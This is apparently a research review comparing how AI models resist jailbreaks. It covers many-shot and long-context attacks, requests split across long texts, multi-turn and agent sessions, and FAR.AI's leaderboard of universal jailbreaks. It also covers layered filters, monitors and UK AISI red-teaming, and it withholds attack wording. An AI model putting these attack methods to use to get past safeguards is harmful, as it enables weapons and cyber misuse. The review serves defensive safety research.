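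No model in these studies withstood every multi-turn attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 did comparatively well in MT-JailBench, where the most successful of three attacks worked on 21% of requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's highest rate was 31%. We can't tell from these figures whether the Claude models are more robust than GPT-5.6 Luna, because the attacks and budgets differed. HarmBench has also been public since 2024, so developers may have trained newer models on its requests or similar ones.

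These studies don't cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which are among the strongest models available to the public in December 2026. Results for older or smaller models from the same companies don't show how these three would respond to the same attacks, particularly if the companies run different filters around them.

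## Does a longer context make a model easier to break?

"Context length" can mean at least four things, and changing one may make a model safer while changing another makes it less safe. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

- **Window size** is the capacity of the model's context window.
- **Amount of text** is how much of the window a particular prompt or conversation fills.
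- **Use of distant text** is how well the model finds and applies something from much earlier.
- **Safeguard coverage** is how much of the conversation the filters and monitors around the model read.

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) puts the typical context window in early 2023 at about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. A year later, some models could take a million tokens.

A small context window leaves less room for attacks that need a lot of text, but it can also make a model easier to break. When a conversation outgrows the window, the model loses the oldest part, which may include the provider's instructions or a sign of what the user wants. Suppose a user mentions wanting to poison someone, then asks an innocent-looking chemistry question 5,000 tokens later. A model with a 4,000-token window would receive only the chemistry question. A larger window could hold both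 messages, but this helps only if the model connects them.

### Learning from examples

The best-known long-context attack fills a prompt with made-up exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and puts the real request at the end. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues found that five such examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. On questions that tested for malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

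The effect grew along a power law:

average of −log(probability of the harmful answer) = *C* × *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

The left side is zero when the harmful answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. On the right, *n* is the number of examples, *C* sets how unlikely the answer is to begin with, *α* sets how fast that changes as examples are added, and *K* is the floor for the left side. The table shows an invented case with a single answer, where *C* is 8, *α* is 0.5 and *K* is 0.

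| Examples | −log(probability) | Probability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 2 | 14 |
| 64 | 1 | 37 |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61 |

Every fourfold increase in examples halves the value in the middle column. Researchers can therefore measure the trend on short prompts, where the attack almost never succeeds, and predict how long a successful prompt would have to be. The prediction fails if *K* is well above zero. With a *K* of 2, the probability would never pass 14%, however many examples the attacker added.

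Safety training raised *C* but left *α* almost unchanged, even when it included examples of this attack. In the invented case, doubling *C* to 16 means that the attacker needs 256 examples instead of 64 to reach 37%. If the window holds only 100 examples, the attacker can no longer reach that level, but if it holds 256 or more, the attacker only needs a longer prompt. Anil and colleagues accept that raising *C* might be enough for a model with a limited window, but they also found that adding another jailbreak shortened the prompt needed.

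"Many-shot Jailbreaking" tied the attack to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Performance on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, also followed power laws. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from harmful examples, as larger models often do from harmless ones. If the same mechanism causes both kinds of learning, it may be hard to remove the weakness without damaging a useful ability. Similar curves are only indirect evidence of a shared mechanism, though.

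Defenses outside the model worked better than training. In one test with 205 examples, adding warnings before and after the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, while adding examples of refusals only cut it to 54%. Anil and colleagues didn't measure how the warnings affected responses to harmless requests. The basic attack requires a developer interface, because ordinary chat apps don't let users insert a fake conversation history.

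*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law on a later model, Llama 3.1 8B. The power law is harder to check on closed models because the test needs the probabilities a model assigns to its words, so Anil and colleagues had to leave out Google's models.

### A theorem about long prompts

The power law is a pattern in data, while *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a result about an idealised model. If training makes a behaviour rare but not impossible in such a model, some long enough prompt will bring it out.

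They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Safety training gives the bad part a very small starting weight, *α* (not the *α* of the power law). Each sentence of the prompt then shifts the weights. A sentence that the bad part would be more likely to write than the good part moves weight towards the bad part, according to Bayes' rule:

log-odds after the prompt = starting log-odds + sum of the shifts from each sentence

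Suppose the odds of the bad part start at one in a million, a log-odds of about −13.8, and each sentence adds 0.5 to the log-odds. The odds become even after 28 sentences (13.8 ÷ 0.5, rounded up) and pass 99 to 1 after 37. Training that made the behaviour a thousand times rarer would add only about 14 sentences in each case, because the length depends on the logarithm of the odds. Reducing the shift per sentence from 0.5 to 0.1 has a larger effect, since the attacker would then need 139 sentences to reach even odds.

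The theorem gives a length that is always sufficient:

sentences needed = (log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4) ÷ *β*

Here *β* is the smallest average shift per sentence, and *ε* is how close the model's behaviour must come to that of the bad part, on a scale from −1 to +1. With *α* at one in a million, *β* at 0.5 and *ε* at 0.01, a prompt of 40 sentences is enough, though a shorter one may also work.

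Wolf and colleagues extended the result to conversations. The model's own refusals count as evidence for the good part, so the attacker needs more text in total than with a single prompt. Similarly, He and colleagues later found that attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely succeeded after an early refusal.

In experiments, about three sentences were enough to make a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters disagreeable. A protective instruction at the start delayed this by about one sentence. The sentences came from a copy of the model that the researchers had trained to misbehave, as a stand-in for the model's badly behaved part. They also found that *β* was about five times higher in the safety-trained model than in the version without that training. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

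### Where the theorem may not apply

The proof requires that the bad part has some weight and stays bad whatever the prompt. It also requires the two parts to differ by at least *β* per sentence, on average, however long the prompt gets. The model has to weigh all of this text as Bayes' rule prescribes, and the prompt has to fit in the context window.

Real models may not meet these conditions. A model that makes poor use of distant text will give the first sentence less weight than the last. Anil and colleagues' data also suggest that the shift shrinks as a prompt gets longer. If every sentence added 0.5 to the log-odds, the bad part would go from a 1% chance to a 99% chance within 19 sentences, but power laws rise much more gradually. In an extension by Wolf and colleagues, the shift shrinks over time, which changes the relation between rarity and length.

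The theorem also applies only to the model itself. A filter could block a prompt for containing 28 obviously malicious sentences, or a provider could limit prompt length. And the theorem proves only that some suitable long prompt exists. Twenty-eight sentences about gardening would not normally shift the model towards its bad part.

### Length or content?

Some experiments have found that irrelevant text can weaken safeguards anyway. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of text and tested them on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models. The attacks' success depended mainly on the prompt's length rather than on how many examples it contained. Harmless examples worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Meaningless text also worked. Neither the theorem nor learning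 from harmful examples explains these results.

Most of these prompts also included an instruction to take on a malicious role. When the instruction was safe, the models largely resisted until the prompt neared its maximum length. The results may therefore show only that filler weakened the models' resistance to a malicious instruction, not that random text alone jailbreaks them.

Success also didn't rise steadily as the context grew. With the malicious instructions, it typically peaked within about the first thousand tokens, fell, and rose again near the limit. This doesn't necessarily contradict the power law, because Kim and colleagues counted answers that a judge found harmful, while Anil and colleagues measured the probability of particular answers. Training may also have changed which attacks work. Meta trained Llama 3.1 against attacks that use many harmful examples. Before its chat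 training, Llama 3.1 8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones, but afterwards the pattern reversed.

*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) also reports that adding harmless text to a request raised success rates on several models.

In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested a more ordinary kind of filler, long documents. They gave 16 models 1,543 risky instructions, both alone (the short test) and with related documents averaging 5,424 words (the long test). In the long test, they tried each instruction before and after the documents and counted the result as safe only if both answers were safe. This makes the long test stricter, because a model has two chances to fail. The last column below squares the short-test score to estimate what the long-test score would be if the documents made no difference and the two answers were independent. All figures are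 percentages of safe results.

| Model | Instruction alone | With documents | Expected from two tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 76.8 | 88.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9 | 51.6 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.6 | 19.1 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 | 13.4 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 | 54.3 |

The stricter rule could explain most of the fall for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only about a third of it for Llama 3.1 8B. Four of the models in the table had almost the same score without documents but scored between 13% and 52% with them, a difference that a short test would have missed. Lu and colleagues found that related documents made models less safe, so the fall is partly due to what the text contained.

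A newer study, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026), varied length and content together. It took 100 harmful requests and either stated each one plainly inside a long text or split it into incomplete pieces that the model had to combine. The table shows the percentage of answers that did not fully carry out the request when it was split into two pieces.

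| Model | Plain, 64,000 tokens | Divided, no added text | Divided, 16,000 tokens | Divided, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 87 | 75 | 82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 81 | 84 | 79 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 100 | 57 | 67 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 84 | 68 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98 | 91 | 67 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 48 | 20 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 | 33 | 3 | 2 |
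| Average of 15 models | 95 | 60 | 46 | 45 |

On average, length alone lowered the score by 5 points when the request was plain. Splitting the request lowered it by 40 points before the researchers added any text, and extending the context to 64,000 tokens lowered it by another 15. Almost all of that further drop occurred by 16,000 tokens. Splitting the request therefore had a larger effect than adding text around it.

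The averages hide large differences between models. Length hardly affected Claude Haiku 4.5 and made Qwen3-Next somewhat safer, but gpt-oss-120b went from the safest model in the table to one of the less safe ones. Fu and colleagues also found that models could usually put together harmless requests divided in the same way, and that the position of the pieces in the text made little difference. The models found the pieces of harmful requests but often failed to refuse what they added up to, so poor use of distant text doesn't seem to be the main problem. Giving models more time to reason led to more refusals, but it took more computation and didn't eliminate the unsafe answers.

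### Long conversations and agent sessions

Context also grows as a conversation continues. In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested how 15 models respond when an attacker who has already tried one jailbreak simply asks another harmful question.

After a successful jailbreak, follow-up questions on the same subject got harmful answers 53% to 65% of the time on average, depending on the opening attack. The range was 10% to 18% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 59% to 93% for Mistral 7B. The researchers also asked unrelated harmful questions, whether or not the first attack had worked, and got harmful answers 20% to 29% of the time on average. Some of the models might have answered those questions in a new conversation too, so it isn't clear how much the earlier exchange contributed.

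Most of these conversations had only two turns. Yang and colleagues tested up to five turns on two Llama 2 models, and the rate jumped from 3–4% on the second turn to 67–80% on later ones. Selection probably explains the jump, because the later figures appear to include only conversations in which the model had already answered the second question. The study is better evidence that a jailbroken model tends to stay jailbroken for a few turns than that long contexts weaken safeguards. The models are also old, as the paper's first draft dates from June 2024.

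Agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools, can run for much longer. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four agents on harmful and harmless tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. The table shows how random padding affected refusals of the harmful tasks.

| Model | Window (tokens) | Refusals as padding grew |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the window's limit |
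| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% |

The paper is inconsistent about how far Grok's refusal rate fell. The abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, while the results section puts it at half the original rate, or about 40%. Either way, refusing less didn't make Grok more dangerous in this test, because by 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even the harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's success on harmless tasks also halved, from 80% to 40%, so its extra refusals may have been a sign of confusion. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. A test of long sessions therefore needs to measure how much harm the agent can still do as well as how often it refuses.

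In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It gave the example that ChatGPT may suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI was describing people in distress who were using ChatGPT, not attackers, so this is evidence that long conversations can weaken safeguards even when nobody is trying to break them.

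OpenAI has since reported progress. According to The Decoder, the company said an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Both figures come from internal tests of deliberately difficult cases. Without the starting rates, readers can't tell from these figures how often the safeguards still fail.

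A longer context can help the defender if the model and its monitors use it. ChatGPT can now use short safety notes about earlier conversations, so a warning sign in one chat can affect its response in another. For agents, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews a whole run, because a series of acceptable-looking actions can lead to an unacceptable result. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember better helped a model stay within its instructions for longer.

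### Does window size predict vulnerability?

Window size limits some attacks. Llama 2's 4,096-token window restricted how many examples Anil and colleagues could fit into a prompt. This limits what an attacker can try, but it doesn't show how the model handles text that fits.

Models with the same context window can differ a lot in safety. Qwen2.5 7B and 72B both support 128,000 tokens, but with documents in the prompt, the 7B model was safe 19% of the time and the 72B model 31%. The four agents also show no consistent relationship between window size and safety. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast had the two largest windows, and their refusal rates moved in opposite directions.

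Comparing old models with new ones doesn't settle the question, because developers have changed their safety training and filters while expanding context windows. A better test would extend one model's window, keep its safety training the same, and compare the two versions on prompts of equal length to see whether the extension weakened the model. Testing the extended version on prompts too long for the original would then show whether the extra room helps an attacker. None of these studies ran that experiment, so there is no good evidence that a model with a larger window is easier to break at a given prompt length.

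## How far apart are deployed models under the same attacks?

Most of the results so far come from small or older models, often without the filters that protect commercial systems. The most complete public comparison of leading commercial systems is the AI Security Leaderboard, which FAR.AI launched in July 2026. Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through each company's API, with whatever filters the company had running. They found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of the systems and none for the other two.

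### How the test works

The attacks combine 67 techniques, most of which the researchers took from papers, code repositories and online communities. They wrote their own versions because companies tend to patch attacks whose exact wording is in circulation. Twenty-three of the techniques can carry a harmful request alone, and the other 44 strengthen or disguise an attack built on one of those 23. More than 100 million combinations are possible. The researchers drew 1,000 at random and had one experienced attacker choose another 500.

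The 360 harmful requests include 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half state a harmful purpose. The other half are technical questions that mention no purpose but ask for information with little legitimate use. Outside experts reviewed the technical questions and mostly agreed that they were harmful, though agreement was lower for chemistry and explosives.

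Timm and colleagues tested in three stages, separately for each system and domain. Trying every combination on every request would have taken more than two million attempts across the four systems.

| Stage | Requests in the domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

A combination that passed the last stage counted as a universal jailbreak for that system in that domain. The short first stage should screen out few of these. If the requests are independent, a combination that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing the first stage, while one that works 20% of the time has a 6% chance.

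An automated judge counted an attack as successful only if the answer complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. This standard is much stricter than checking whether the model refused.

### Results for the four systems

The table shows how many combinations were universal in at least one domain and how much the researchers spent on random search per jailbreak found.

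| System | Random (of 1,000) | Expert (of 500) | Spend per jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |

On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 2%. The expert hadn't tuned the combinations to any particular system.

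These counts also show that the same attack can work reliably on two leading systems but not on two others. The expert chose only 500 combinations, so at least 116 of them (385 + 231 − 500) must have been universal on both Grok and Gemini, though not necessarily in the same domain. None of those was universal on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

A test without jailbreaks would have missed most of these differences. Timm and colleagues also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 360 requests and Fable 5 to none. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so for one request, so they look equally safe on this measure. When the researchers asked each system to classify the requests, Gemini labelled or blocked all 360 as harmful and Grok all but one, so the weaker systems were not simply failing to notice the harm.

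*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varies more than a hundredfold between systems. An attacker using FAR.AI's tools would probably have to spend over $14,000 to find one for either of the stronger systems, if one exists. That figure is a lower bound calculated from the number of combinations that failed, whereas the $58 figure is an average over many successes. A separate estimate of the cost of finding just one jailbreak allows a fairer comparison. In chemistry, that cost is $102 for Grok, $307 for Gemini and more than $14,200 for each of the other two, a gap of at least 139-fold for Grok and 46-fold for Gemini.

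The choice of method also changes which domain looks weakest. FAR.AI's launch statement gives an average price, again, of $24 for breaking Grok in cyber, its cheapest domain. In the model, which discounts near-copies of the same jailbreak, the price is $206, the highest for any domain in which random search broke Grok. The ranking of the systems is more stable than these prices, since it stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

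*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* had already reported a large gap between models in 2025, with attack success rates from 2% on Claude Opus 4 to 96% on a small Mistral model for requests related to weapons of mass destruction. But those models differed a lot in size, while all four systems on the leaderboard were their companies' flagships.

### One system can be strong and weak

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four systems, including Grok and Gemini. Both broke in every other domain.

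Grok's safeguards had recently improved in biology but not in the other four domains. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in biology against the previous version, Grok 4.3, but none were against Grok 4.5. In the other domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more.

Filters are a likely reason for the difference. The researchers recorded how often each system blocked a plain request before the model began to answer. The table shows the percentage blocked, averaged over the two halves of the request set.

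| Type of request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82 | 99 | 100 | 90 |
| Chemical | 39 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Cyber | 0 | 0 | 100 | 88 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6 | 0 | 100 | 11 |
| Explosives | 0 | 0 | 100 | 8 |

Gemini and Grok blocked most requests in biology and few elsewhere, which roughly matches where they resisted the attacks. However, Grok blocked 39% of the chemical requests, and chemistry was still its cheapest domain to break in the cost model. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked almost none of the chemical requests at this stage, yet no combination was universal in that domain, so the model's own refusals or a later check must have prevented one.

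The judge's errors also weaken the biology result. When Timm and colleagues checked the judge against 600 human-labelled answers, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and a third of those in biology. If it missed a third at random, a combination that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 48, short of the 54 needed to count as universal. Ten combinations did reach that threshold on Grok 4.3, so the judge probably misses fewer of the detailed answers that strong jailbreaks produce. Still, some jailbreaks that should have counted as universal may have fallen just short, especially in biology.

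### Which techniques helped

Random search has one advantage over expert choice. Each technique appears in many unrelated combinations, so its average effect can be separated from that of its neighbours:

marginal lift = success rate of combinations with the technique − success rate of combinations without it

If combinations that include a technique succeed 8% of the time and the rest succeed 5% of the time, the technique's lift is 3 percentage points.

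The published report withholds the details of successful attacks but shows how the lifts are distributed. The five techniques that the expert favoured most relative to random search all had positive lifts. Five others that the expert left out had lifts near or below zero, so adding them either made little difference or hindered the attack. Timm and colleagues single out three techniques that helped on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, and three more whose effect varied with the system or domain, so the two systems share some weaknesses but not all.

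Because lift is an average, a technique with no overall lift may still help when combined with certain others. Part of the expert's skill may have been knowing which techniques to combine.

The random and expert combinations tended to succeed against the same systems in the same domains. Across the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a domain, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean an identical order). Random search shows where a system is weak but greatly understates how weak it is. It also understates how widely a jailbreak can apply, because most of the random jailbreaks were universal in a single domain, while many of the expert's worked in three or more.

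### What the leaderboard leaves out

Every attack on the leaderboard is static, including those with a follow-up message. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks because running a new search for every request would have cost too much, though they note that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust systems. The two zeros are therefore strong evidence of resistance to known, ready-made attacks, but only weak evidence that the systems would resist a patient attacker who learns from each reply.

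The ranking might change too. Cisco tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single-turn prompts and 7,000 multi-turn attacks, and the models ranked differently on the two kinds of test. A complete reversal seems unlikely because the gap between no jailbreaks and several hundred is so wide, but the order within each pair could easily change.

A model with no universal jailbreak can still give harmful answers. A combination that worked on three of the first eight requests would not have been tested further, and one that worked on 70% of the full set would not have counted as universal.

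The researchers could not avoid some differences in the settings. They first screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium level of reasoning and the other two models at a high level. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference should have made Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two that held out, easier to jailbreak.

### Open-weight models

The MLCommons benchmark, whose first complete results appeared in October 2026, covers eight open-weight models and 24 requests in each of eleven hazard categories. Maple and colleagues found that the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack.

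That average comes almost entirely from the smaller models. The three smallest had an average gap of about 21 points. If the average weights all eight models equally, the other five must have averaged roughly zero. Three of the larger models had negative gaps, which could reflect real resistance or a failure to understand the altered prompts. Maple and colleagues call the effect of size tentative because they tested so few models.

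Under attack, unsafe answers increased most for violent crime and indiscriminate weapons. Models rarely gave unsafe answers about weapons or child sexual exploitation when asked plainly, but did so more often under attack.

The benchmark's average attack success rate of 18.65% isn't directly comparable with FAR.AI's hundreds of universal jailbreaks, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose one of eleven attacks always works on a model and the other ten never do. The average success rate is 9%, but anyone who knows the working attack can get whatever they want. If each attack instead works 18% of the time, the average is twice as high, but none of them is a universal jailbreak. The benchmark also tests only single-turn attacks.

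Open-weight models differ widely in how often they carry out dangerous requests, even without a jailbreak. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model-ranking company Arena chose 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave them to 15 open-weight models acting as agents in an isolated test environment. On average, the models carried out the request in about 15% of runs. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, 8.4% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

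Arena ran each request five times. The share of requests that succeeded at least once was 28.8% on average and 68.3% for MiniMax. Five independent runs with a 44.2% success rate would have produced at least one success on about 95% of requests, so MiniMax must have refused some requests consistently.

### Newer systems

The July leaderboard results predate the strongest systems of late 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of these. It gives the chance that a single attempt, whether single-turn or multi-turn, breaks a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan has run both the chemical and biological tests on 54 models, and the table shows the percentages for three from November.

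| System | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 |

Gray Swan's results still show a gap between OpenAI and Google, but it is far smaller than the hundreds against none in FAR.AI's count. This doesn't show Google has caught up, because Gray Swan measures single attempts, while FAR.AI counted attacks that work on most of a domain. A system with a low average attack success rate could still have a few reliable jailbreaks.

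Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people can adapt their attacks. In the November 2026 contest, which covered 24 models, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, ten of them would break GPT-6.1 Terra about 3% of the time and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL about 70%.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of 56 models that tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without any outer filters. This is a reasonable picture of what an attacker would face, but a low score for an open-weight model may reflect the missing filters as much as the model's own training.

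### The layers around the strongest systems

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, sorts current practice into changes to the model, measures around the deployed system, and testing before release. The tests help developers decide whether the other measures are good enough.

Timm and colleagues credit the results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced constitutional classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These filters are trained on examples generated from written rules about what is and isn't allowed. OpenAI followed with several layers of defence for ChatGPT Agent in July 2025.

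The layers check different things. If an attacker asks for the answer in code, a filter that reads the text may miss it. The model's private reasoning doesn't have to follow the user's instructions about format, so a monitor that reads the reasoning may still detect what the model is about to do. Another kind of monitor reads the model's internal activations instead of its words. Timm and colleagues expect this kind to be harder to fool in many cases, because it is tied to the model's understanding of what it is writing.

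How much protection each extra layer adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the others. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same attacks.

The leaderboard can't separate these contributions. Fable 5 blocked every plain request before the model answered, but the published figures don't show which layer stopped the disguised requests.

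Better evidence comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI gave SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, several versions of the same model with different safeguards. In a test about evading screening, an early version with the outer biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests, while every version with the full safeguards refused them. The outer classifiers were therefore at first responsible for nearly all the refusals on this test.

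Testing only the complete system would have missed the problem, because the outer classifiers blocked the requests that the model itself did not refuse. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without those classifiers, so the risk no longer depended on a single layer of protection.

The leaderboard tests only harmful requests, so a model that refused every biology question would do very well on it. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) also covers harmless requests, using 542 biology prompts that range from harmless to extremely dangerous. Most of the models it tracked changed little between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. A comparison between deployed models can therefore go out of date within about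 a month.

### The weakest capable model

FAR.AI draws a broader conclusion from the spread. An attacker whom one system refuses is likely to try another. The outcome then depends on whether the attacker gives up or gets caught before finding a system that helps. On this argument, the protection that safeguards give society is set by the weakest system that is good enough for the attacker's purpose:

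attacker's cost = lowest cost of breaking any available model that can do the task

By the July estimates, a chemical jailbreak costs about $102 if Grok can do the task. That figure would triple if Grok were as robust as Gemini, but it wouldn't change if Fable 5 were ten times harder to break. FAR.AI therefore proposes a minimum standard for every frontier developer, based on defences that some of them already use.

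FAR.AI's own work provides a small example of an attacker's options. The researchers got many harmful requests, along with sample answers for the judge's lists of details, from a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. They also used open-weight models to rate how harmful the requests were, because closed ones often refused. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adds that a single fixed attack text works on many requests, and that nobody can patch copies already downloaded.

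A jailbreak is of little use to an attacker if the model can't do the task. Suppose a weak model complies with 90% of attempts but, when it complies, gets a difficult procedure right only 2% of the time, while a stronger model complies with 5% and gets it right 80% of the time. An attempt then produces correct help 1.8% of the time from the weak model and 4% of the time from the stronger one. For the hardest tasks, the safeguards on the most capable models may therefore matter most, even if those models are also the most robust.

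Jailbreaking can widen this difference in ability by degrading weaker models more than stronger ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on several Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about a third of its benchmark performance on average, while more capable models lost less, and the most advanced jailbreaks barely reduced performance. An attacker who breaks a leading model can therefore get nearly all of its ability.

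The most capable models are not necessarily the best protected. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that capability scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also flagship models, and they may be as useful for many harmful tasks as the models that resisted the attacks. The leaderboard doesn't show how useful they are, because its judge checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct.

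## Has any deployed model proved immune?

No public test has shown that a deployed system is impossible to jailbreak. How close a system has come depends on which of these statements its developer wants to make:

- **No jailbreak:** no attack gets past the safeguards, even once or on a minor request.
- **No universal jailbreak:** some attacks work in particular cases, but none works on most harmful requests in a domain.
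- **None found within this effort:** particular testers looked for a jailbreak, using certain methods for a certain time, and didn't find one.

A single successful attack disproves the claim that a model has no jailbreaks, but the claim that it has no universal jailbreak can still be true after any number of narrow attacks succeed. Testing can't prove either claim. It can only show that testers found no such jailbreak with the effort they spent.

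### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested leading AI systems since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the first public overview of the results in December 2025. Testers posing as attackers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. These jailbreaks reliably drew out prohibited information, and the answers were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

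Xander Davies, a researcher at the institute, uses "universal jailbreak" to mean one that lets a user carry out a harmful process requiring many interactions with the model. The institute was therefore counting failures under sustained use, not isolated bad answers.

Some systems had nevertheless become much harder to break. UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. The earlier system took 10 minutes, because the expert could use a publicly known weakness. The later one took more than seven hours, and the expert had to invent a new attack. The institute described this as about 40 times more effort. The two attacks worked about equally well.

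This comparison covers only two systems, so it doesn't give an industry average, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended domains. It also compares the time needed to look up an existing attack with the time needed to invent a new one. If the seven-hour jailbreak became public and nobody fixed the weakness, the next attacker might need only minutes. Seven hours is also less than a day's work for one expert, although UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

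Progress elsewhere was slower. Some recent systems could still be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find. Systems that resisted attacks in biology were often easier to break in other domains, and some answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. UK AISI attributes these differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

The institute still sees value in safeguards that experts can break. Models with a given ability tend to get cheaper to build, so less careful developers will eventually have models as capable as today's best. Strong safeguards on the leading systems can delay misuse until then, giving defenders time to prepare.

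In February 2026, UK AISI researchers Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that an automated adaptive search had beaten safeguards of a kind that had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, after doubling the number of staff working on its cybersecurity safeguards. The US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic said that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. However, UK AISI had made some progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

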